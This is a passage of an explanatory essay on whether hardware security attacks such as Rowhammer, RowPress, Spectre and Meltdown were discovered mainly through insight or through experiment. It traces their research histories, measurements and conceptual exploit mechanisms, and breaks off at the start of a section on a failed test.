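# Are new classes of computer attack found by insight or by experiment?

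## What does it mean for discovery to be limited by insight or by experiment?

Computer security depends on enforcing boundaries. One program should not be able to read another's passwords, and a web page should not be able to change the operating system's memory. An attack is a way around such a boundary. Most newly reported attacks repeat a familiar mistake in a new place, but occasionally someone finds one that defenders had not planned for. For example, Rowhammer flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly reading nearby rows, and Spectre and Meltdown recover secrets from work that a processor has done and then discarded.

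The discovery of a new class of attack is limited by insight when the idea is missing and anyone who had it could confirm it in an afternoon, and by experiment when the idea is easy but the equipment is missing. Better reasoning quickly brings more discoveries if ideas are scarce, but if measurements are scarce, even a brilliant reasoner has to wait for someone to take them.

The answer depends on where the relevant facts can be found. The rules of a published protocol are all written down, so a careful reader can find a flaw in them by reasoning alone. A commercial processor is largely a black box, a system that outsiders can study only through its behaviour because its internal design is undisclosed. How strongly one memory cell disturbs its neighbour depends on manufacturing details that don't appear in any manual.

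Insight is reasoning that yields a new hypothesis about how security could fail, or that reveals what a known oddity means for security. An experiment is any trial, on a real or simulated system, whose result the researcher could not have been sure of beforehand. Tooling, the instruments and programs that make experiments possible, cheaper or automatic, belongs on the experimental side, though the distinction is less clear than it sounds.

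### Caches, guesses and leaking capacitors

Main memory is slow compared with a processor, so the processor keeps copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. A program cannot list what a cache holds, but it can time its own reads, and a fast read means the data was already there. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) describes a standard way to use this. The attacker clears a piece of shared memory from the cache, waits, and then times a read of it. If the read is fast, the victim used that memory during the wait. If what the victim reads depends on a secret, the timing reveals something about the secret. This is a side channel, a physical or timing effect through which a system reveals information it was not meant to.

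Processors also avoid waiting by working ahead. Suppose a program should continue only if a number is within some limit, but the limit hasn't arrived from memory yet. The processor predicts the outcome from past behaviour and continues along the predicted path. This saves time if the prediction is correct; otherwise, the processor discards the results and goes back. It also discards results when an instruction turns out to be illegal after later instructions have already run. Researchers call this discarded work transient execution.

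When the processor discards the work, it restores everything a program can officially see, but not the state of its microarchitecture, the internal and mostly undocumented design by which it carries out instructions. In particular, the cache still holds whatever the discarded work fetched. Schwarz, Van Bulck and colleagues (2019) write in *ZombieLoad* that for many years people regarded this internal state as invisible to programs, so they often considered only the officially visible state when thinking about security.

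Main memory is usually DRAM. Each cell stores one bit as charge on a capacitor, behind a transistor that works as a gate. The cells form a grid, in which a wire along each row opens every gate in that row at once and wires down the columns carry the charge out. Reading even one bit therefore means opening a whole row. The charge leaks away, so the memory controller restores it periodically, at least every 64 milliseconds in current DDR4 chips. As manufacturers shrink the cells and pack them closer, reading one part of the grid increasingly disturbs the charge in another.

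Fuzzing means running a system on very many generated inputs and watching for unexpected behaviour. A fuzzer needs a test oracle, an automatic check that tells it whether a trial has found something. For ordinary software, checking for crashes is often enough. A transient leak causes no crash and no wrong answer, so a fuzzer that looked only for those could miss it indefinitely. Detecting it requires an oracle that checks for traces in the cache, and whoever builds that oracle must already suspect that such traces matter. The MITRE corporation's public catalogue of security weaknesses has an entry on transient execution, *CWE-1420*. It lists black-box fuzzing of processors as a demonstrated method of detection, but rates its effectiveness only as "opportunistic". It also warns that automated checks for known weaknesses may be no use against unknown ones.

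### When is an attack new?

An attack class is a family of attacks that share one underlying mechanism, and a variant is a new member of a known class. This distinction can be hard to apply. In May 2019 two teams published attacks that read data in transit through the line-fill buffer, a small holding area between a processor core and the rest of memory. Van Schaik, Milburn and colleagues (2019) presented theirs, *RIDL*, as a new class. Schwarz and colleagues described ZombieLoad in the same paper as both a "Meltdown-type" attack and a novel category of side-channel attack. The Hacker News (2019) listed both names under a single flaw number.

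Part of the trouble is that people draw the line for different purposes. Canella and colleagues wanted to guide defences, so they classified attacks by what triggers the transient execution. Spectre-type attacks follow a wrong prediction and Meltdown-type attacks follow a faulting instruction, and the two need different defences. They did not count NetSpectre as a variant because it only applies a known Spectre variant over a network.

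MITRE's catalogue sorts weaknesses, rather than attacks, by how abstractly they can be described. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* lists the levels as "pillar", the most abstract, then "class", "base" and "variant". Transient execution as a whole is only a "base" weakness. Constable, a security researcher at Intel Labs, recounts that none of the existing entries fully fitted the original Spectre flaw. Intel proposed one new entry at the end of 2021, and the proposal grew into a two-year effort with other chip companies over how to tell the different kinds of weakness apart.

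For memory chips, measurement can do more to settle whether a class of attack is new. An attacker using Rowhammer opens and closes a row tens of thousands of times, whereas RowPress keeps the row open for a long time. Yağlıkçı, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *RowPress*, found that fewer than 0.013% of the cells that flip under RowPress also flip under Rowhammer, and that the two respond differently to temperature. Researchers have an incentive to call what they find new, but an overlap that small is hard to explain with one shared mechanism. Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025), in *ColumnDisturb*, then reported disturbance that travels along the column wires and reaches as many as 3,072 rows, whereas Rowhammer and RowPress affect only a few neighbouring rows. *ColumnKeeper* (2026) accordingly counts three phenomena.

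Classifying attacks by mechanism seems right for a question about discovery, since the mechanism is what somebody had to discover. By this rule ZombieLoad and RIDL are variants, because both still rely on discarded work leaving a trace. Other people will count classes differently, which affects the answer. Someone who recognises only a few very broad classes will tend to see a few great leaps of insight, while someone who divides the same history finely will see mostly people exploring a known idea with better instruments.

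### Four steps, not always in order

Discovering a new class of computer attack takes four steps: noticing or guessing a mechanism, turning it into a testable hypothesis (such as that a particular bit will flip under certain conditions), running the test, and showing that the effect breaks a security boundary and is not just a reliability problem. Different people can take these steps, years apart, and what delays one step may not delay the next.

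With RowPress, noticing the effect and measuring it were separate steps. Yağlıkçı and colleagues, at ETH Zürich, acknowledge that the memory maker Micron had mentioned the effect in two earlier patents, under the name "RAS Clobber". The Zürich team added measurements on 164 chips from all three major manufacturers. Holding a row open for 7.8 millionths of a second cut the number of openings needed to flip a bit by a factor of 17.6 on average. At 70.2 millionths the factor was 159.4, and in extreme cases, with the row open for 30 thousandths of a second, a single opening was enough. Probably no one could have worked out those figures from the patents. The team then wrote an ordinary program that flipped bits on a machine with built-in Rowhammer protection, where a conventional Rowhammer program failed. They thought it could serve as the basis for a demonstration attack.

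ZombieLoad was demonstrated before it was explained, if it has been explained at all. Schwarz and colleagues sent Intel a working demonstration of a closely related leak in March 2018 and told the company two months later which buffer they held responsible. When they published in 2019, they could show data leaking between programs and between virtual machines, but they had only a hypothesis about why, which they said they could neither prove nor disprove. An attacker can exploit a leak without knowing why it happens, but someone working only from theory would have needed at least a roughly correct explanation to predict this one.

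### Documents, ordinary machines, laboratories

How much a researcher can find out also depends on access. A researcher with only documents can read manuals, standards, patents and published papers. MITRE lists reading processor specifications as a moderately effective way to find transient-execution weaknesses, and names features to look for, such as predictors and permission checks that happen out of order. That advice dates from after Spectre, though, and knowing what to look for is most of the insight. Documentation can also be scarce. Schwarz and colleagues had to rely on Intel's patents because the official documentation of the fill buffer was what they called "nearly non-existent".

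A researcher who can run programs on ordinary machines can do much more. RIDL works from code with no special privileges, including JavaScript in a web browser. Such work is experimentation rather than just thinking, because the researcher does not know what the processor will do until the program runs.

Canella and colleagues drew a tree of possible transient-execution attacks, saw branches that nobody had tried, and tested them on commercially available processors from Intel, AMD and ARM. They found six overlooked attacks, while other branches produced none. The classification helped them choose what to test, but only testing could show which attacks worked.

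Laboratory equipment allows trials that no ordinary program can run. The Zürich rigs use a programmable chip to send memory commands with exact timing, while heater pads hold the memory at a set temperature. For the RowPress measurements, the researchers also switched off the periodic refresh, and with it the chips' own defences, so that neither would mask the effect. Some effects barely show when refresh is running normally. Yüksel and colleagues tested 216 DDR4 chips on 28 modules, and column disturbance flipped bits within the normal refresh window on only one module, so a programmer with an ordinary computer could have looked for a long time without seeing it.

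### Which input was scarce?

Nearly every discovery uses both insight and experiment, so asking which one produced it doesn't help. The limiting factor is the input that would have brought the discovery forward the most if the field had had a little more of it. For example, we can ask whether giving the field a better instrument some years earlier would have brought the discovery forward more than giving it a sharper reader of the documents it already had.

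Historical comparisons can suggest what limited a discovery, though nobody can rerun history to check. The physicist Freeman Dyson made one in The New York Review of Books in 2003, in a review of a book on Albert Einstein and Henri Poincaré, who both reached the equations of relativity in 1905. Dyson judged that they had an equal grasp of the technology of the day and an equal taste for philosophy, and differed only in their openness to new ideas. Einstein discarded the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, while Poincaré kept it. Dyson concluded that ideas made the difference.

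The opposite pattern suggests that discovery was limited by tools. *Predictable serendipity* (2026), a study of more than 750 major discoveries, found that those that look like luck tend to come soon after a powerful new instrument, and that other researchers with the same instrument could have made them. But near-simultaneous discovery is weaker evidence for tools, because a newly published idea can also lead to it. RIDL and ZombieLoad came out in the same month without a new instrument, but both teams knew the published idea of Meltdown, which only a small circle had known two years before.

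The limiting factor can also differ from person to person. An engineer with the design files could look up what an outsider has to establish through weeks of timing measurements. Experiment therefore limits the outsider, while the engineer may lack only the suspicion that an attack is possible.

### Dyson's two kinds of revolution

Rickard's *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions* excerpts a talk in which Dyson complained that Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* had led a generation to believe that new concepts drive all great changes in science. Dyson counted seven major concept-driven revolutions in five hundred years, including quantum mechanics, and about twenty driven by tools, such as the telescope in astronomy and X-ray diffraction in biology. A concept-driven revolution explains old things in new ways, while a tool-driven one discovers new things that need explaining.

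The counts are one physicist's impression, but there is firmer data. Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, classified 761 major discoveries and found that 75% used experiment, 94% used observation and 6% used neither. He also concluded that all of them required sophisticated methods or instruments, but he counts mathematics as a method, so even Roger Penrose's proof about black holes qualifies. The fact that a discovery used an experiment doesn't show that experiments were the scarce input. A list of successes also leaves out the years when the tool was available but nobody had thought of the idea.

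Krauss's later paper, *Discovery tools* (2026), traced ten instruments and methods behind many Nobel Prizes and found that most cost under $1,000 to develop, in 2025 prices. Krauss takes this as support for investing in tools. It also suggests that the tools were delayed because nobody had thought of them, not because money or materials were lacking. Much security tooling is similar, since a program that times memory reads costs almost nothing to write once someone sees a reason to write it. A discovery can therefore be tool-driven in Dyson's sense and still depend on someone first having the idea for the tool.

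The complexity of modern processors is another reason to expect tools to matter. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar argues in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology* that scientists tend to make progress on complicated systems with instruments before theory, because the theory is too hard to work out. His argument may apply less to processors than to molecules, because people designed processors and the design is written down somewhere.

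Dyson's distinction can be applied to attacks by checking how each one was discovered. A concept-driven discovery should rest on facts that were available for years before anyone saw the danger in them, while a tool-driven discovery should begin with a measurement that surprised the person who took it.

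## Was Rowhammer found by measuring or by thinking?

Rowhammer was only partly a tool-driven discovery. It began with computers that failed under heavy load, and a university group that had just built its own equipment for testing memory made it public. But by then engineers had suspected for decades that using one part of a memory chip could disturb another, and a short program on an ordinary computer was enough to flip a bit. People still had to test chips to learn how many repeated accesses that takes and how many of the chips on sale would fail.

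### How reading one row changes another

Each time the memory controller opens and closes a row of DRAM, the changing voltage on the row's wire moves a little charge into or out of cells in the neighbouring rows. Normally this does no harm, because the next refresh restores every cell to its full value. But if the controller opens and closes the same row often enough between two refreshes, the small changes add up until the charge in a susceptible cell crosses the threshold between 1 and 0. The next refresh then reads the wrong value and writes it back at full strength.

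Ordinary programs rarely cause this, because the cache serves most repeated reads without touching main memory. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, wrote a short program that bypassed the cache and alternated between reading two rows that cannot be open at the same time. Without special privileges, it flipped thousands of bits on three generations of Intel processor and a few dozen on an AMD one. A control version that repeatedly read a single address flipped none. The controller could leave that row open between reads, so the flips came from opening and closing rows rather than from reading them.

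The 2014 team could not say what the charge was doing inside the chip. They offered three hypotheses from earlier studies, and Mutlu and Kim later reported in *RowHammer* that at least two major manufacturers had confirmed all three as potential causes. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) gives a more detailed account. Defects near the hammered wire trap electrons while the wire is on and release them when it turns off. Some of these electrons drift into a neighbouring cell and turn a stored 1 into a 0. The chip's layout alternates along the row, and in every second cell the wire instead pulls electrons out. Not all of them return, so a 0 can become a 1.

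### Who noticed it first?

Onur Mutlu, who led the university group, recounts in *Retrospective* (2023) that the group had been working since late 2010 on what goes wrong when manufacturers shrink DRAM. In 2011 and 2012, it built a test platform to study how long cells keep their data. The platform used FPGAs, the same kind of programmable chip as in the later RowPress rigs.

The group was also testing flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives. It knew that reading flash cells disturbs other cells, and wanted to know how common this was in DRAM. Mutlu and three students spent the summer of 2012 at Intel, where they finished calibrating the platform and used it to study Rowhammer. The group had both the equipment and a reason to look for the problem, though Mutlu writes of "stumbling on" it.

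Others knew of the effect first. On 30 June 2012 Intel applied for a patent on a way to detect it. The patent, *Row hammer condition monitoring* (Greenfield, Bains and colleagues, 2015), describes computers with DDR3 memory, the standard of the time, that failed intermittently under heavy workloads. Researchers had traced the failures to repeated access to a single row. For one manufacturing process, the patent gives the dangerous number of accesses as 550,000 within the 64-millisecond refresh window. The memory industry already called the effect "row hammer". Mutlu acknowledges that people in industry knew of the problem in 2012, but doesn't say how his own group first heard of it.

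Chip testers had been working on related faults for longer. Disturbance between cells goes back to the Intel 1103, the first commercial DRAM chip, and manufacturers screened for it. In 1999 van de Goor and de Neef, in *Industrial Evaluation of DRAM Tests*, applied 44 well-known tests to 1,896 chips and concluded that existing fault models left much unexplained. Kim and colleagues cite the same study for a factory test called "hammer", which writes to each cell a thousand times and checks that its neighbours haven't changed. This was the right kind of test for Rowhammer, but flipping a bit took at least 139,000 accesses in the 2014 study, so a vulnerable chip would probably have passed.

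Huang, Yang and colleagues (June 2012), in *Alternate hammering test for application-specific DRAMs and an industrial case study*, complained that hammering tests already took too long. They designed a faster one based on the chip's layout and the highest rate at which real applications access memory. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016), in *RowHammer*, estimated that a test to reveal every disturbance error could take days or weeks, whereas manufacturers catch most other DRAM faults fairly easily.

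Publication took almost two years from that summer. In May 2013 the group submitted its paper to MICRO, a leading computer architecture conference, which rejected it. The researchers then tested more chips and did more work on defences. ISCA, another leading conference, accepted the paper for 2014, though two of the six reviewers opposed it. Intel's earliest patent application on the subject became public in January 2014, while the paper was under review.

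Outsiders had little other information about Rowhammer. Aichinger's *The Known Failure Mechanism in DDR3 memory called "Row Hammer"*, a white paper from about 2014, reports that the problem had appeared in some data centres but was "curiously void" from the minutes of the body that sets memory standards. Her company sold equipment for detecting Rowhammer, so she had a reason to stress the danger, but the patent supports her account of the failures. From 2012 to 2014, public researchers therefore knew little about a problem that engineers at several companies already understood.

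### What the test platform measured

Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules, the small circuit boards that carry the chips, from three major manufacturers. They put eight FPGA boards in a heated chamber, normally at 50°C. In the most detailed version of the test, they filled a module with a known pattern, opened and closed a single row every 55 billionths of a second for at least a full refresh window, and read the whole module to see what had changed before moving on to the next row.

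"Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them" reports errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules tested. The oldest vulnerable module dated from 2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 was vulnerable. In the three modules studied most closely, the first error appeared after a neighboring row had been opened 139,000, 155,000 and 284,000 times. In the worst case, one cell in 1,700 could flip.

Several of the results went against reasonable expectations. Hammering flipped very few of the DRAM cells that lose their charge fastest when undisturbed, though these might seem the most likely to flip. The team identified about a million of these leaky cells in each of three modules, and hammering flipped only 700, 220 and 19 of them. The number of errors changed by less than 15% when the team moved the temperature 20 degrees up or down, even though a cell's retention time falls by almost half for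 every 10°C increase. Newer chips weren't always worse, and the most recent modules from one manufacturer had almost no errors, perhaps because it had adjusted its process.

The researchers also couldn't find any pattern in where the susceptible cells lay, but the same cells kept flipping. Of the cells that flipped at least once in ten rounds of testing, between 73% and 78% flipped in every round. An attacker can't work out in advance which cells in a particular chip will flip, but can find out by testing the chip and then rely on the results.

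### From a fault to an attack

Security researchers had known for more than a decade how to exploit a flipped bit. *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* (Govindavajhala and Appel, 2003) describes an attack on Java, which runs untrusted programs in the same memory as trusted code. Java keeps the two apart by checking beforehand that a program uses each piece of data only as its declared type. This protection works only if memory keeps whatever a program wrote there. The attacking program passes the check, then fills memory with objects, almost all of whose fields hold the address of one particular object. If a random error changes one of those addresses, the program can usually follow it to something of the wrong type, and from there read and write anywhere in Java's memory.

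The researchers could calculate the odds of success before trying the attack. The chance that a random flip is useful equals the number of stored addresses, times the number of usable bits in each, divided by the total number of bits in memory. On one system, the program created 422,066 objects with 249 addresses each, and 26 of the 32 bits in an address were usable, which gives 70% in a memory space of 467 megabytes. For errors anywhere in the memory of a smaller machine, the formula predicted 32%, and the attack succeeded in 33% of 3,032 trials. This kind of prediction worked because people had written the software's rules and the researchers could read or test them, but no similar formula existed for the chip underneath.

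The 2003 attack relied on memory errors that its program could not cause. An attacker with physical access could cause them by heating the memory, and the researchers heated it to 100°C. A remote attacker had to get the program running and wait for a cosmic ray. Rowhammer removed the wait, because an unprivileged program could now cause the errors itself.

Kim and colleagues wrote that, with some engineering effort, their program could probably become an attack that takes control of a computer, but they left that work to others. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) published two such attacks in March of that year on the blog of Google's Project Zero security team. One escaped from a sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted code. The other took full control of a Linux machine.

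The Linux attack targets page tables, in which the operating system records which parts of physical memory each program may use. The attacking program makes the system create so many page tables that they fill most of the memory. A flipped bit in one entry then probably makes that entry point to another of the program's own tables. The program can then edit its own permissions and so reach all of memory. As in 2003, the attacker fills memory with data that becomes useful when corrupted. The repeatability of Rowhammer makes this easier, because the program can first find a cell that flips in a useful position and then try to get a page table placed there.

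This step also took experiments, though they required few resources. Seaborn and Dullien tested 29 laptops and saw bit flips on 15. Dullien found that hammering the rows on both sides of a target row worked far better than hammering one side. To do this, they needed to know how far apart the memory addresses of neighbouring rows were, which they couldn't look up. On one laptop model, they inferred the distance by recording which distances produced flips most often.

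Seaborn and Dullien suspected that nobody in industry had published an attack earlier because manufacturers saw Rowhammer only as a reliability problem. Apart from the 2014 paper, none of the public material they had seen on Rowhammer discussed security. Security researchers knew that bit flips were exploitable, but most hadn't heard that a program could cause them. Too few people knew both facts for this step to happen sooner, and an attack followed within a year after the 2014 paper put the facts together.

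### Getting past undisclosed defences

Manufacturers responded by refreshing memory more often, and then by building a defence called target row refresh into DDR4, the next generation of chips. This defence is meant to detect which rows a program is hammering and refresh their neighbours early. According to Mutlu, manufacturers claimed these chips were free of Rowhammer. The manufacturers didn't disclose how the defence chose its rows, so researchers were again studying a black box.

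TRRespass, published in 2020, got past the defence by hammering more rows at once than it could track. *Uncovering TRR*, from 2021, worked out how the defences behaved. The researchers chose rows whose data they knew would fade after a certain time without a refresh, switched off normal refresh, hammered nearby and checked which rows still held their data. The hidden defence must have refreshed any that did. Mutlu reports that the method could reconstruct the defences almost completely in all the chips tested. He had built the original platform to study fading data, and the researchers used knowledge from that work to study the defences.

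Blacksmith, from 2022, required much less understanding. It is a fuzzer that generates patterns for hammering different rows at different rhythms and keeps the ones that flip bits. It flipped bits on all 40 DDR4 modules tested. This kind of search suits memory better than processors, because checking for an error only requires comparing what is in memory with what should be there. Even so, Blacksmith found only new variants of a known class.

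Researchers had the equipment to find RowPress in 2014 but missed it. To show that Rowhammer was caused by opening and closing a row, Kim and colleagues also opened a row once, read from it many times and then closed it. They saw no errors in the three modules they tried, and concluded that repeated switching was the cause. Nine years later the same research group published its RowPress measurements, in which holding rows open did flip bits. The 2014 chips may have been immune under the test conditions, since they were older and the test ran at a moderate temperature. But after the negative result, researchers also had no reason to keep varying how long the row stayed open. They seem not to have suspected that this time mattered, at least outside the companies that had patented the idea.

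The pattern has continued with newer memory. In 2025 a team from ETH Zürich and Google flipped bits in DDR5 chips from SK Hynix with an attack named Phoenix. The team found by experiment that the chips' defence did little or no monitoring during some refresh intervals, then timed the hammering to fall within them. The same year, a University of Toronto team worked out the undocumented arrangement of rows in the graphics memory of an Nvidia A6000 card, then used Rowhammer on it in an attack named GPUHammer. Both teams started from a public idea and had to work out unpublished details of the particular hardware.

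### What could a careful reader have predicted in 2011?

Suppose someone in 2011 had read everything public on memory chips and security, but could run no experiments. The main facts needed to think of Rowhammer were available. Cells were getting smaller and closer together, engineers had long known that they disturb each other, and factories had a test named after hammering. Reading was known to disturb flash memory. The 2003 paper explained how to exploit a flipped bit, and Intel's manuals described an instruction that lets any program clear data from the cache. A very good reader could have put these together and suspected that a program might flip bits in memory it isn't allowed to touch.

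The same reader could also have calculated how many times an attacker can open a row between refreshes. Opening and closing a row takes about 50 billionths of a second, and the refresh comes every 64 thousandths of a second, so the limit is about 1.3 million. Greenfield and colleagues make almost the same calculation in the patent. Whether 1.3 million is enough depends on how many openings it takes to flip a bit, and that number was not in the public literature. The factory test suggested only that a thousand was normally safe. If the true figure had been ten million, Rowhammer would have been harmless. It turned out to be 139,000 in the worst of the three modules measured, and it differed by a factor of two among them.

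Simulation might not have supplied the figure, since it was a poor guide even much later. In *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance*, Luo, Yüksel and colleagues (2025) tested 96 DDR4 chips with hammering patterns that earlier studies had simulated at the level of single transistors. The simulations predicted that hammering from both sides would suppress flips from 0 to 1, but the real chips flipped in both directions, and the flips from 0 to 1 needed fewer openings. Luo and colleagues concluded that either the simulations were missing an important mechanism or researchers had misread the layout of the chips.

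*Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* resolves much of the conflict. Its simulations match the chips once they include the positions of the defects that trap electrons. The direction of flip that a defect favours depends on which of two wires it is near. But nobody designs these defects into a chip, and they differ from cell to cell. The paper explains why one direction is more common overall by inferring where defects gather, which no one has yet checked directly. So a simulation can now explain a measured result well, but predicting the flips in a particular chip would require measuring that chip.

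The flips are not entirely random, and someone reasoning about them could have predicted more than the 2014 results suggest. The 2026 study found that when a program hammers from one side, cells that can flip from 0 to 1 alternate with cells that can flip from 1 to 0, in a pattern that repeats every 64 or 512 bits. This matched the expected effect of the chip's layout in every case on all but one module, and in 99.7% of cases on that module. Someone with the layout and the right theory could therefore have predicted which way a cell would flip, but not whether it would flip.

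Someone who only read documents could reasonably have suspected Rowhammer, but not discovered it. With a few ordinary laptops, they might have got much further. Seaborn and Dullien saw flips on about half of the laptops they tried, including one from 2010, using randomly chosen addresses and no laboratory equipment. The FPGA platform was essential for showing how widespread the problem was and what affected it, but probably not for finding out that it existed.

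By that reckoning the idea was scarcer than the equipment, but better reasoning could have saved only about two years, because the oldest vulnerable module in the 2014 study dates from 2010 and engineers had traced the failures by the middle of 2012. After that, publishing what the industry knew would have helped more than better reasoning or better instruments. It is also easy, in hindsight, to overrate how much someone could have worked out from reading alone. In 2011 Rowhammer would have been one of many plausible predictions about how memory might fail, including some about heat and leaky cells that sounded just as good and turned out to be wrong. Someone would still have had to run tests to find out which predictions were right.

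## Were Spectre and Meltdown found by thinking or by measuring?

Researchers found Spectre and Meltdown mainly by thinking about how processors work, and checked their ideas on ordinary computers. They needed no FPGA boards or heated chambers, and the features that both attacks exploit had been in commercial processors since the 1990s. But Meltdown also depends on a design choice that Intel hadn't published and that its rival AMD had made differently. The first person to publish the idea behind Meltdown tested it and reported that it didn't work.

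### How discarded work gives away a secret

Suppose a program holds a list of 100 entries and lets others ask for any of them by number. Before each lookup, it checks the number against the list's length. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) describes how an attacker gets past such a check. The attacker first makes valid requests, so that the processor predicts the next one will be valid too, and then asks for a position far beyond the end of the list when the list's length isn't in the cache. Fetching the length from main memory can take hundreds of clock cycles, and meanwhile the processor works ahead as though the request were valid. It reads whatever is at that position, which may be part of a password, and then reads a part of a second list that depends on that value.

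When the length arrives, the processor detects the wrong prediction and discards both results. But one part of the second list remains in the cache, and which part it is depends on the secret. The attacker times a read of each part, and the fast read reveals the secret value. By repeating this for other positions, the attacker can read the program's memory piece by piece.

Spectre can also exploit jumps. Programs often jump to an address they first have to fetch from memory, and the processor predicts that address from earlier jumps. On the processors that Kocher and colleagues studied, one program's jumps could influence the predictions for another program. An attacker could therefore choose a piece of the victim's code that would leave a trace of a secret in the cache, and make the victim briefly run it at the wrong moment.

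In Meltdown, the attacking program tries to read memory that belongs to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can usually access all of the computer's memory. The processor is designed to block this, but on a vulnerable chip the block takes effect too late. Processors start instructions out of order to reduce idle time, then finalize the results in the program's original order, and raise errors only at that final stage. By then, later instructions may already have used the forbidden value to determine what to load into the cache. The processor discards the value, but the attacker recovers it by timing, as in Spectre, though Meltdown doesn't need the processor to make a wrong prediction.

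Spectre tricks a program into leaking data it is allowed to read, whereas Meltdown lets a program read data it isn't allowed to read. Kocher and colleagues demonstrated Spectre on Intel and AMD processors and on ARM-based phone chips. Meltdown affected most Intel processors and some ARM designs but apparently nothing from AMD, according to *When Performance Is Pursued Above All* in Communications of the ACM. Operating systems can block Meltdown by leaving the kernel out of the memory map that ordinary programs use, but this doesn't stop Spectre. Daniel Gruss, a member of the team at Graz University of Technology in Austria that helped discover Meltdown, recalls in *Software-based Microarchitectural Attacks* (2018) that the researchers first tried to describe both flaws in one paper but soon agreed that they didn't belong together.

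### What had to come first

Both attacks need a way to see what the discarded work left in the cache. Anders Fogh, a researcher at the security company G DATA, came close to finding both flaws. His history of the ideas behind them, *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (Fogh, 2018), traces their foundation to work on cache timing from around 2005. Another milestone, in his view, was a 2014 paper by Yuval Yarom and Katrina Falkner on Flush+Reload, the standard way of timing reads from shared memory. Kocher and colleagues recovered secret data using Flush+Reload, which is only a short program, and a closely related method.

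Researchers then used cache timing to attack the kernel. Operating systems place the kernel at a random address so that attackers don't know where it is. In 2013 Hund, Willems and Holz noticed that when an ordinary program tries to read kernel memory, the processor does much of the work before it reports an error. The timing showed where the kernel was, though not what it contained. In *Using Undocumented CPU Behaviour to See into Kernel Mode and Break KASLR* (2016), Fogh and Gruss located it with prefetch instructions, which prompt the processor to fetch data early. The same year, Dmitry Evtyushkin and two colleagues located it using the part of the processor that predicts jumps.

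Fogh writes that by the end of 2016, researchers knew that processors did more work than necessary on forbidden reads and that predictions could leak information. He calls Meltdown a "blind spot" surrounded by other research, although most people didn't believe there was a flaw there.

Some warnings were much older. Hackaday's *Spectre and Meltdown Attackers Always Have the Advantage* (2018) reports that Trammell Hudson, a security researcher, found a paper from the early 1990s on the danger of fetching data into the cache across privilege boundaries. This is probably Sibert, Porras and Lindell's 1995 paper on security pitfalls in Intel processors. Its readers knew of the danger but didn't have Flush+Reload to turn it into an attack.

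Intel had told programmers about the behaviour that Spectre exploits. Its optimization manual mentions that a processor may read data into the cache "via the wrong path of a mispredicted branch". Intel offered this as advice on writing efficient programs, not as a security warning.

### Sixteen months of doubt

Fogh and Gruss discussed the possibility of Meltdown well before anyone found it. *Transient Execution Attacks* (Gruss, 2018) dates the conversation to 3 August 2016, when they were about to present at the Black Hat security conference their work on locating the kernel. They concluded that someone would have found such a big flaw long ago. That November, Fogh raised the idea with Michael Schwarz of the Graz team, who replied, according to the Taipei Times, that Intel couldn't possibly have made so serious a mistake.

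Both objections assumed that Intel would have caught the flaw in testing, and neither was about how processors work. The assumption was poor because the attacks work even when every part of the processor gives the correct official result. In a 2023 oral history with Yost, Paul Kocher, who led the Spectre paper, explains that such problems are hard to see because caches and speculative execution are each well understood and can each work as intended, yet are insecure in combination.

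Fogh kept returning to the idea. He had also been looking for covert channels, hidden ways for two programs to pass information, and had become frustrated enough to automate the search. He told G DATA (2018) that in January 2017 he connected this work with his research on how processors enforce privilege rules. In February another researcher, Halvar Flake, encouraged him to continue, though Fogh didn't expect it to work. On 20 March, while sitting in the audience at a conference talk, he got a partial demonstration working on his laptop. It showed a leak from speculative execution but wasn't a full attack.

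Fogh then visited Graz and proposed a joint project. He remembers the visit being in March, while Gruss dates it to 20 April. Everyone, including Fogh, was busy and "super skeptical", so they decided to finish their existing projects first. Fogh did most of his processor research after hours, since his job was mainly to help customers with malware and other security problems.

Jann Horn, a 22-year-old researcher in Google's Project Zero team, started from the documentation. *How a 22-Year-Old Discovered the Worst Chip Flaws in History* (Davies, 2018) reports that he began reading Intel's manuals in late April 2017 to check that the hardware could handle a demanding program he had written. He read that data the processor fetched after a wrong guess would stay in its memory, and realised that an attacker might be able to recover it. His colleague Felix Wilhelm pointed him to research on jump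 prediction. Earlier attackers had watched how a victim's jumps affected the predictor, and Horn saw that an attacker could instead use the predictor to control what the victim ran.

Horn reported Spectre to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June. He says this first report didn't mention Meltdown. His team had discussed whether a program could read kernel memory directly, as Meltdown does, but thought it unlikely. They tested it anyway, and Horn reported Meltdown on 22 June, according to Gruss.

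Kocher, who had recently left his full-time job at the chip company Rambus, started instead by asking where designers had traded security for performance, he told Scientific American for *Meltdown and Spectre Expose the Dark Side of Superfast Computers*. Speculative execution was an obvious candidate. According to an account of one of his talks by Cadence, a chip-design software company, he began by wondering how the processor in his own PC might be vulnerable. According to Gruss's timeline, Kocher and Mike Hamburg, a co-author of the Spectre paper, were thinking about speculative execution from early 2017. Kocher had no inside knowledge of the chips and didn't learn of Horn's work until he had reported the flaw himself.

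The Graz team had already built a defence against Meltdown without knowing it. On 4 May 2017 they posted KAISER, a change to the Linux operating system that removes the kernel from the memory map of ordinary programs. They meant only to stop attackers from locating the kernel. In the autumn they noticed developers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft working hard on the patch, sometimes without giving reasons. Amazon found that one version made certain operations take about 400% longer, yet still wanted every Linux user to have it. Accepting such a slowdown made no sense for a minor problem, so the Graz researchers concluded that the companies were hiding a major one.

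On Sunday 3 December they ran the tests and read kernel memory. They sent Intel the code the next day, and learned more than a week later that Horn had been first.

The Graz team's history is close to a controlled comparison. Its members had discussed the idea in 2016, heard it again from Fogh in the spring of 2017, and presumably had suitable computers the whole time. The main change by December was that they had good reason to believe the flaw existed. Fogh had also published his method by then, so the comparison isn't perfect, but disbelief probably delayed them by at least several months.

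### A correct idea that failed its test

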